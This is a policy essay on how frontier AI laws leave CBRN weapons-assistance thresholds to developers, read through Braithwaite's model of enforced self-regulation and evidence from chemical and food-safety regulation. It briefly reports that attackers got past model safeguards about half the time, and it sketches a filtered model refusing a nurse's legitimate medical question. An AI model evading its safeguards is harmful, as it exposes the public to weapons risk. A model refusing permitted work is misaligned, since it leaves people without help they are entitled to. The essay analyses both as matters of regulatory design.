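# Enforced self-regulation and the definition of prohibited AI weapons assistance

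## What frontier AI laws ask developers to decide about weapons assistance

Frontier AI laws regulate the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar acts, and the European Union addresses many of the same issues in a code of practice under its AI Act. The catastrophic harms these laws name include mass killing with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that someone built with a model's help.

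Almost any competent chatbot can explain some chemistry, so someone has to decide how much help is too much. California's act names the harm but leaves that decision to the company that sells the model. The act, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a document that describes, among other things, how the developer defines its thresholds for dangerous capability. The legislature did not require any public body to approve those thresholds.

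### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same model can draft letters, repair software and answer questions about virology. Frontier models are among the most capable of these at a given time. Because capability is hard to write into a statute, California's legislature instead defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of refinement. The duty to write thresholds applies only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

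A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same core steps in all of them: the developer assesses what its model could do, takes measures to reduce the danger, and publishes its plan for both, often with redactions.

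Under a framework, a company promises to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back if testing shows that the model can do a certain dangerous thing. In *Path to Astra*, a notice of 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's own framework, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that threshold, ran evaluations and judged the result. Its conclusion was inconvenient for the company, which is some evidence that a company will apply a threshold it has set for itself, but not that the threshold is in the right place.

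Frameworks have mattered for weapons as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

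### Uplift

Developers ask about uplift, which is the difference between how well a person performs a task with the model and how well the same person performs it with whatever they would otherwise have used. They look at this difference because a model that knows some chemistry is not alarming in itself, since libraries hold plenty of chemistry. The size of the uplift depends on which task the tester picks and what the tester allows the person to use when working without the model.

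How much AI models help novices depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that could be solved at a computer. The novices with models did better on nearly every task and outscored experts on several. A table of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the gain as 4.16 times the accuracy, in a study of 57 novices. The same table lists a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, where models made no significant difference to the main outcome but helped modestly with intermediate steps. Laboratory work is closer to what a weapon-maker would have to do, but the trial used models from mid-2025, so its result gives little reassurance about the much stronger models on sale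 now.

Baselines vary just as widely. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave novices more help on a bioweapons planning task than a competitor's model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection treated the result as one input among several.

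Reflection's choice has a decent argument behind it, because holding back a model that adds nothing to what people can already get protects nobody. But when every company reasons this way, each new model is slightly more helpful than the last without showing much uplift over it, and the help available to a would-be attacker keeps increasing. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic.

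The same review compares the AI frameworks with the practice of older industries, which set limits on the probability of harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An AI developer's threshold instead describes what a model can do, so the likelihood of harm has to be inferred.

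A legislature probably could not yet have set a comparable number for AI and weapons. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common numerical floors for several kinds of risk and concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support one. That is a serious reason for lawmakers to hold off on setting a figure, but a weaker reason for leaving the judgment to the company, since a public body could exercise judgment under the same uncertainty.

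### Three lines that are easy to confuse

Debate about weapons assistance tends to treat "the line" as one thing. There are at least three, and different people draw them.

Legislators write the statutory definition of harm. California's covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon and so materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. An engineer testing an unreleased model cannot observe such an incident and has to rely on other evidence.

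Developers set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they say they will strengthen safeguards or withhold the model. Anterola and colleagues compare the current wordings. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI asks about "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Google DeepMind about uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues argue that these thresholds are alike only in wording, because companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold or comparing thresholds across companies.

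The refusal line separates the requests a deployed model answers from the ones it declines or blocks. It is the only one of the lines that an ordinary user encounters. Developers draw it partly by training the model to refuse and partly with filters on its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. Users can still sometimes get answers to requests that the developer meant to refuse. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

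Suppose two companies have equally capable models and both accept California's harm definition word for word. Company A compares its model with a search engine, finds that novices do far better with the model, and declares that the model has reached the company's threshold. It then installs a filter that blocks most questions about chemical weapons. Company B compares its model with a rival's chatbot, finds no difference, and installs no filter. If a nurse asks each model how an emergency department should prepare for patients from a chemical attack, company A's model refuses and company B's answers.

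Nobody in this story disagrees about the statute. The nurse's answer is in hospital manuals, and California's definition excludes information that is available in much the same form outside an AI model. Yet the companies have reached opposite conclusions about whether their models are dangerous, and only one of them helps the nurse. Reaching the threshold also doesn't determine which requests a model refuses. Company A could have declared its threshold reached and still built a narrower filter that let medical questions through. The companies would have just as much latitude if the user were malicious, and nobody could tell from the figure of 50 casualties which of them had chosen badly.

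The legislature excluded publicly available information but declined to count other AI models as public sources. It did not, however, stop a developer from using another AI model as the baseline for its own threshold, as company B did.

### From company policy to statute, 2023–2026

Developers began writing these documents before any legislature required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies could change the terms at any time.

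Britain's government recommended such policies in October 2023 in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit and to set their own thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose these thresholds and to define them with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

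A day later, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on thresholds of their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that companies would establish the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". The countries named help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons as one of the risks. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were still describing a fragmented landscape and an urgent need for common minimums, which suggests that governments had made little progress on their thresholds.

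California nearly enacted a stricter law that same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 targeted what it called "critical harms", including the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The bill would have required developers to be able to switch off models under their control and to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

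Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He still wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which recommended transparency as a way to build up evidence.

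The European Union's code of practice followed in July 2025, with a safety and security chapter that calls on developers to define their own risk tiers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, without the shutdown requirement or the board. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. It also requires developers to publish frameworks. These must "describe in detail" how developers will check models for catastrophic capabilities, according to a survey of American state laws in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to mandate independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January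 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Legitimacy or ratification

This history supports the reading that the legislatures merely ratified limits the companies had already set. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* judges that much of the act codifies what large companies already claim to do, and Anthropic endorsed the final text while noting how closely it matched its own practice. CSIS found that across the states, the most demanding bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

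The same facts allow a more generous reading. Elected legislators considered a heavier law and a lighter one, and an elected governor publicly chose between them and explained why. A developer that ignored its own framework in 2023 risked only embarrassment, but in California it now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish the framework, so outsiders can hold the company to it. Legislators may also have had good reason to believe that nobody outside the companies yet knew enough to write a better threshold.

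Both readings accept that the laws give developers' lines legal force. They disagree about whether the lines also gain public legitimacy, meaning that the public has good reason to accept them as rules made by someone with a right to make them. If they don't, the laws merely ratify them, giving effect to a company's rule although no public body has judged its content. The Australian regulatory theorist John Braithwaite described a design between leaving firms alone and writing their rules for them. In his model of enforced self-regulation, each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and breaking them is an offence. Whether the frontier AI laws confer legitimacy or merely ratify companies' rules depends largely on whether they include anything that serves the same purpose as the agency's approval.

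## Enforced self-regulation and the regulatory models it is confused with

Braithwaite was a criminologist who thought governments were failing to control corporate crime. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts from a shortage of inspectors. No government could afford to check every workplace, set of accounts and product design regularly, and Braithwaite doubted that bigger budgets would ever close the gap. But companies could be very good at inspecting themselves. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

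Company inspectors could also use methods that government inspectors could not. One quality manager suspected that if his laboratory staff found a drug sample at 80 per cent strength, they would assume a testing error and record 100 per cent. He slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would notice, a test that a government inspector had no legal authority to run.

A company that can catch its own violations may not want to. Braithwaite expected that companies left to themselves would stop violations that were costing them money or that cost nothing to fix, but would commonly ignore the rest. Enforced self-regulation was his attempt to use a company's own knowledge and inspectors without leaving the company free to ignore them.

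### How the model works

The government compels each company to write a set of rules fitted to its own operations. A regulatory agency reads the draft and approves it or sends it back if it is too weak. Before the agency decides, citizens' groups and other interested parties may comment.

The legislature sets minimum standards, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below them. In Braithwaite's examples for coal mining, a statute might forbid the agency to approve any company's rules unless they guaranteed better safety than existing federal law did, or tell it to run its approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. For pollution, a legislature might define a level of ecological threat that was intolerable in all circumstances. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies also promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, but the companies were to define those thresholds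 themselves.

Once the agency has approved the rules, the company must enforce them through an internal compliance group that is independent of the managers whose work it checks. This group does most of the inspecting. Government inspectors mainly check whether the group is independent and tough enough, partly by counting how many rule-breakers the company has disciplined. They also make occasional spot checks of their own.

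Managers can still overrule the group, but if they refuse to correct a violation or to discipline the people responsible, the compliance director must report the refusal to the agency. A director who doesn't report it commits a crime. The group's routine reports stay confidential because Braithwaite wanted its staff to write frankly.

A company commits an offence if it breaks the approved rules, even though it wrote them and even if the breach does no damage to the larger goal. Braithwaite cited a case in which Chrysler had departed from specifications in a government-approved certificate but argued that its cars met the federal emission limits anyway. An appeals court upheld the penalties. On the same principle, an AI developer would be liable for skipping a test it had promised to run, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

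Braithwaite mainly used company accounts to illustrate the model's potential benefits. Most countries required companies to keep "true and fair" accounts or to follow accepted standards, and prosecutors could do little with such phrases because a defendant could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its practice. A rule written for one company could be precise enough to make a breach hard to deny. But a company has no obvious reason to write a precise rule against itself. "Significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance", two of the phrases in developers' weapons thresholds, are about as loose as "true and fair". In Braithwaite's scheme, it is the agency that can insist on more precise wording.

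### Why let firms write the rules

Another argument for enforced self-regulation, besides better inspection, was that rules for a single company can change faster. Under a general regulation, an agency that lets one drug maker replace an old quality test with a better one has to worry that every other drug maker will demand to drop the test too, including those with no replacement. With company-specific rules, it can accept the better method. If researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, the government can order every company to tighten its rules at once, and willing companies can start following their new rules while the agency argues with the rest.

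Braithwaite also hoped that companies would take rules more seriously if they had written them. One drug company executive had told him that if the firm fudged its research results, it was the health department's job to find out. That would be harder to say about a rule the company had written itself. He conceded that this commitment, which was part of the appeal of company-written rules, would weaken when an agency rejected the company's draft and eventually approved something the company liked less.

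Companies would also pay for most of the inspecting, which he thought only fair.

### The weaknesses Braithwaite admitted

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses of enforced self-regulation and did not claim to have answered them all. Some concern time and money. An agency would have to read a rulebook from every company, and the companies would have to wait for its answer. Mine-safety officials, who already approved operators' own plans for ventilation, dust and roof supports, told him that most plans took a couple of person-days to review and an innovative one took up to thirty. Public participation adds to the wait. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve a nuclear construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. An AI agency would have few frameworks to review because there are so few frontier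 developers, but nearly every one would be the innovative kind that can take thirty person-days, and a 29-month review would outlast several generations of models.

Braithwaite's scheme also raised legal doubts. In 1936 the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let coal producers fix prices, wages and working conditions in their industry, and Braithwaite left open how his scheme would survive a constitutional challenge. He also considered whether a separate law for each company would make law look arbitrary, and replied that this depended on how firmly agencies insisted on the same absolute minimums everywhere. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that managers often can't get their own staff to obey a safety rule until the government backs it. Braithwaite counted this in his favour, since the government would back companies' rules under his scheme.

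Businesses might find it easier to co-opt an agency that deals with them one at a time. National campaigners will fight a weak nationwide pollution standard, but few will contest one factory's permit. Local people sometimes do, as when miners forced the mine-safety agency to reverse its approval of roof plans. Braithwaite thought the danger of cosy local deals was too great for some other questions, such as how much coal dust the air in a mine may hold. For those, he wanted one national limit that no company could negotiate.

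That exception may apply to AI. A roof plan sets out how one mine will protect its miners, while a dust limit sets how much danger is acceptable in any mine. A threshold for weapons assistance does some of both but is more like the dust limit, so by Braithwaite's reasoning it may be something companies should not write at all. In practice, though, nobody has yet produced a defensible number to use instead.

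He conceded that company lawyers would spend longer on the rules than any official could, and that some would slip in provisions whose effect the agency missed. He had "no satisfactory answer" to this beyond a suspicion that short, specific rules would be no easier to evade than long, general ones.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group, whose budget, offices and careers would depend on the company it policed. He proposed that its director report to the chief executive or a board committee, and sign a quarterly declaration that the company had corrected or reported every violation. He had also seen drug companies where such groups regularly won arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. Still, he accepted that no arrangement could remove every threat to a compliance group's independence.

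The remaining objection is that the model lets companies make law. Braithwaite put it in the words of the American judge Louis Brandeis, who had warned of "industrial absolutism", in which corporations are as powerful as governments but hold no elections or public hearings. Braithwaite thought the objection easy to dismiss because companies already made rules and punished people for breaking them, and his scheme would let a democratically constituted government veto those rules. He added in a footnote that the public would have a chance to comment.

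The reply is sound, but it depends entirely on the agency's veto. Without it, the scheme is just company policy backed by legal penalties. Braithwaite discussed one such scheme. Under American clean-water rules, companies that handled or stored oil had to write plans for preventing spills. The plans had to follow federal guidelines and an engineer had to certify them, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed them only if oil spilled. A company that departed from its plan still faced penalties of $5,000 a day. Braithwaite remarked that the agency had gone beyond his proposal. It did so by giving legal force to rules that no public body had approved, which is close to mere ratification.

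### Penalties, capture and a third party at the table

A decade later Braithwaite returned to the model with Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they described it as rules that are privately written and "publicly ratified", and made it part of a wider theory of when regulators should persuade and when they should punish.

They borrowed the tit-for-tat strategy from game theory. The regulator begins by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. The executives in Braithwaite's studies were sometimes out for money and sometimes anxious to do the right thing, and the same person could have both motives. Constant punishment antagonises people who mean well, but relying only on persuasion invites the others to cheat.

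An agency that plays tit-for-tat needs penalties of varying severity, which Ayres and Braithwaite arranged in an enforcement pyramid. The pyramid starts with persuasion at the base and rises through a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown to the loss of a licence. They expected most regulation to happen at the base, because firms would know that the agency could escalate. An agency whose only penalty is to close a firm down is in a weak position, because everyone knows it will rarely do so. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, a later appraisal of Braithwaite's work, calls a pyramid with such a gap "broken". He also reports a common objection from lawyers, that an agency which adjusts its response to a firm's attitude will treat identical breaches differently. He thinks regulators can answer much of this objection by publishing their enforcement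 policies and practices.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole systems of regulation. Its levels, from the base up, are voluntary self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, government-written rules with discretionary punishment, and government-written rules with mandatory punishment. A government starts low and moves up if an industry abuses its freedom. Frontier AI regulation began at the base in 2023, with policies that companies could rewrite at will, and the statutes passed since then have moved it some way up.

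Cooperation encourages capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. In an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they dealt with few companies, oversaw a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, or hired many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that these conditions foster capture and corruption as well as trust. An agency for frontier AI would meet at least the first two conditions from the start, and would probably have to recruit from the developers too.

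The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, also destroy the cooperation between regulator and firm. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed tripartism, which gives a public-interest group three rights. The group and all its members have access to all the information the regulator has. The group takes part in negotiations between the firm and the agency. It can also sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can, so a firm that has won over its regulator can still be taken to court.

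Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that a public-interest group can be captured too. As a remedy, they proposed that groups compete for the seat and that candidates within each group compete to fill it. They used "public-interest group" broadly, so a trade union could take the seat in workplace safety, and perhaps an association of car-rental firms could take it for car quality.

The single seat raises two difficulties when the subject is AI and weapons. First, Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for carrying out rules that the government had already settled, and thought it too narrow a basis for making new ones. Approving a developer's threshold is effectively rule-making, so it would need wider participation. Second, competition for the seat works only if many people can see what the regulator knows, but some of that knowledge has to stay secret because it would help an attacker. A group could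 still take part through a few security-cleared representatives, but its other members would have trouble telling whether those representatives had been too accommodating.

### One food plant under different rules

People often use "self-regulation" for any arrangement in which a firm writes something down. These arrangements differ greatly, as the example of a plant that cooks and packs chicken shows.

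Under voluntary self-regulation, the plant follows a hygiene code that its trade association wrote. No law requires it to join the association or follow the code. Braithwaite thought this was adequate and cheap where little was at stake, as with the durability of toys. He would also allow it to supplement government control where the danger was serious, but never to replace it.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three stages at which government can intervene with legally binding rules: when a firm plans, when it acts, and when its actions have produced a result. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based regulation, applies to the action. It might require a plant to cook every piece of chicken at a set temperature for a set number of minutes. A performance standard applies to the result, for example by capping the salmonella in samples of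 the finished product and letting the plant decide how to stay under the cap.

Management-based regulation applies to planning. The law requires the plant to work out what could go wrong and plan for it, without prescribing the plan's conclusions. The US Department of Agriculture issued such a rule for meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant must trace its production on a flow chart, find the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each. It must also decide how often to check those limits and what to do when a batch exceeds one, and keep records of all this. Officials can inspect the plan and records at any time and penalise a plant whose plan falls short of the requirements, but nobody has to approve the plan before the plant starts work.

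Under enforced self-regulation, the plant would instead send its rules to the agency before relying on them, and the agency could return them. Workers and consumer groups could comment first. In a dispute Braithwaite described in Australian meat-packing houses, health officials wanted the floors washed often, while safety officials wanted them dry because workers carrying knives might slip. He proposed that each slaughterhouse write its own floor-washing rule in consultation with employees and submit it for approval. If a manager at the plant shipped a batch that its compliance group had rejected and refused to put the matter right, the group's director would have to tell the agency. The shipment would be an offence if it broke the plant's own rule, even if nobody fell ill.

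Coglianese and Lazer say that their category, management-based regulation, "resembles" Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and in most respects it does. Both rely on the firm's own knowledge, and both can make a firm answerable for ignoring its plan. But Coglianese and Lazer treat approval by a regulator as something lawmakers may choose to require. They include a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that required companies to write reduction plans, kept those plans from the public, and did not require the companies to carry them out. That law was not enforced self-regulation. A statute can thus be management-based regulation without requiring a regulator's approval, on which Braithwaite's answer to the charge of private lawmaking depended.

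Meta-regulation, a looser term that scholars associate with the Australian legal academic Christine Parker, means regulating how organisations regulate themselves. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, write that management-based rules make government a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to control themselves from the inside and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately. At the chicken plant, an official in this role would care less about today's oven temperature than about whether the hygiene manager has the authority to stop the line. The labels overlap a good deal, and Coglianese and Nash (2006) list both Parker's work and Braithwaite's article as studies of management-based strategies. But meta-regulation describes a role that government can fill in many ways, whereas enforced self-regulation is a particular procedure that includes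 an approval step.

### When planning rules fit, and the case for AI

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation is most justified when firms differ so much, or their technology changes so quickly, that no single prescribed method would suit them, and when government also can't measure the result at a reasonable cost. If firms were alike, officials could prescribe a good method, and if results were easy to measure, they could set a performance standard.

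Food safety roughly fits because plants differ, inspectors can't see or smell most microbes, and some meat has to ship before the laboratory results come back. Even so, the Department of Agriculture added performance standards for *E. coli* and salmonella to its planning rule. A legislature can require a firm to plan and also set a hard limit.

Whether a law should require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both depends on what they would do without it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan yields a payoff M, which the firm learns only after planning. Without regulation, a firm plans if the expected payoff, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

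| What the firm would do if left alone | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|
| Plan, and carry out the plan (E(M) > C, M > 0) | Nothing; a voluntary scheme is enough |
| Not plan, though it would carry out a plan if it had one (E(M) < C, M > 0) | Planning |
| Plan, but not carry it out (E(M) > C, M < 0) | Carrying out the plan |
| Neither (E(M) < C, M < 0) | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer expect the last case to be the most common. They include food safety in it because people who fall ill can seldom trace the illness to a particular processing plant.

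Requiring a firm to follow through on its plans can discourage it from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that the regulator will force the firm to adopt, at a cost of $2 million, though it benefits only the public. The expected result becomes a loss of $100,000, and the firm stops planning or hides what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to carry out plans needs, at a minimum, some rules that keep the planning open to view.

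Frontier developers wrote their frameworks before any legislature required them, so a statute that makes those frameworks binding gives developers a reason to promise less in the next version. Requiring a framework prevents developers from abandoning it, but they can still make it vaguer unless someone assesses its content.

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply management-based regulation to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep technology on a course that officials have chosen in advance. They think AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for officials to choose that course. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but works only while someone holds the other end. The law would require AI companies to look for possible harms, test for them, document what they found and keep watching after release. It might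 require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Coglianese and Crum's argument from variety is convincing for AI as a whole, which includes cancer screening, hiring software and self-driving cars. It is less convincing for weapons assistance, where a handful of companies build broadly similar models and the legislature has already named the harm. They themselves accept targeted prescriptive rules for well-specified risks, and suggest that a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. The speed at which models change and the difficulty of measuring results still support a planning rule for weapons. An agency can't count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, and the findings of uplift tests depend on the task and the baseline.

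Coglianese and Crum also say that a leash should be stronger where an AI tool could do more damage or has a bad record. For a tool with a record of failures, such as leaking sensitive information, they mention that a law might even require a regulator to approve the company's management plan. Braithwaite required this approval for every company. If past leaks can justify it, the possibility that a tool could help someone kill dozens of people presumably can too, though Coglianese and Crum don't discuss that case. They warn that under weaker leashes companies may "go through the motions", producing the required analysis as a formality, and they want regulators or other outsiders to conduct audits to prevent this.

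An audit can establish that a company followed its plan, and may show that the company planned carefully, but it doesn't necessarily settle whether the plan's line between permitted and prohibited assistance was acceptable. Company B in the earlier example, which used a rival's chatbot as its baseline, would have passed an audit that checked only whether it had followed its framework. An agency with the power to approve the framework would have had to decide beforehand whether that baseline was acceptable.

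### The elements of enforced self-regulation

The list below gives the parts of Braithwaite's model that a reader can look for in a statute or code. Asterisks mark public approval and outside participation, the two elements that address the objection that the model is private lawmaking. When a body accountable to elected government approves a rule, it takes responsibility for what the rule says. Participation lets people outside the company and the agency object before the rule binds anyone. Minimum standards also help, but only as far as they are specific. The other elements make a company's rule harder to ignore, but it is still the company's rule.

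1. Compulsion: the law requires each firm to write rules suited to its own operations.
2. Minimum standards: the legislature sets limits that every firm's rules must respect.
3. Public approval*: a public agency judges the content of the rules before the firm may rely on them, and can send them back as too weak.
4. Outside participation*: citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment before the agency decides. In the stronger form that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, a public-interest group also has the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the power to enforce.
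5. Internal enforcement: the firm maintains a compliance group that is independent of the managers it checks.
6. A duty to report: the head of that group must tell the agency when management overrules it, and commits an offence by keeping silent.
7. Public oversight: the agency audits the compliance group and carries out some inspections of its own.
8. Punishable breach: a firm that breaks its own approved rules commits an offence, whether or not harm follows.

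## How firm-written rules have performed in other industries

Most laws that require firms to write their own rules contain only some of these elements. Researchers have mainly studied planning laws for toxic chemicals and food, which usually don't require a firm to get its plan approved. Bank supervisors and the American aviation regulator did have to approve what companies submitted, but companies still won approval for dangerous work.

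### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those states with the rest of the country. Plants under these laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

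This is encouraging because such laws require so little. Massachusetts did not even require companies to carry out their plans. But the states that chose to pass these laws may also have been pressing polluters in other ways at the same time. The figures also come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory, and they are totals in pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen.

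Self-reported figures are reliable only to the extent that the regulator can check them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. According to *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that were easy to monitor.

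### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to self-policing. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a bad compliance record were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

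AI developers wrote their first frameworks in 2023 without any such threat, which on this evidence counts in their favour, but they also had no inspector monitoring them.

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, compared punitive and self-regulatory controls. Two groups of business managers read hypothetical scenarios with varying details and said whether they would commit two kinds of environmental violation. Credible legal penalties deterred the managers most, along with the prospect that people who mattered to them inside the firm would find out and think badly of them. Managers may be less law-abiding in practice than they said they would be. Still, the study suggests that Braithwaite was right to want both an internal compliance group and a prosecutor.

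The earlier research that Simpson and colleagues review is more mixed. One study found that Coast Guard inspections reduced spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. Another found little evidence that enforcing the Clean Water Act stopped violators from offending again.

### Food-safety plans

The planning rule for American meat and poultry plants described earlier is called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Two researchers at the Department of Agriculture's own inspection service credited it with preventing about 190,000 illnesses a year, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP credited for reducing salmonella cases from chicken* (2012). Their estimate covers salmonella from chicken between 1996 and 2000. The USDA Economic Research Service repeats it but reports little further effect. From 1998 to 2008, contaminated poultry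 still made an estimated 650,000 people ill each year.

Hospital records are less favourable to the rule. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, examined 27,790 salmonella admissions among Americans aged 65 and over between 1991 and 2004. They tested whether the trend changed at the start of 1997, when the rule's first requirements took effect. Nationally, admissions were falling by nearly 5 per cent a year before 1997 and continued to fall at the same rate afterwards. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast and stopped in one group of southern states.

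This is a weak test, though, because the records cover salmonella from every source, including foods outside the rule, and the study had no comparison group. As Chui and colleagues acknowledge, admissions might have been higher without regulation. The trend also changed a year too early to be explained by the plans themselves, which the largest plants did not need until January 1998 and the smallest until January 2000.

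Because the department paired the plans with salmonella standards, neither estimate can separate the effects of the two. The standards also had little force. Consumer Federation of America's *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018) criticizes the department for answering repeated failures with more inspectors, more tests and another assessment instead of shutting the plants down. The Federation is an advocacy group, but it quotes the department itself as saying there were no "significant consequences to failing".

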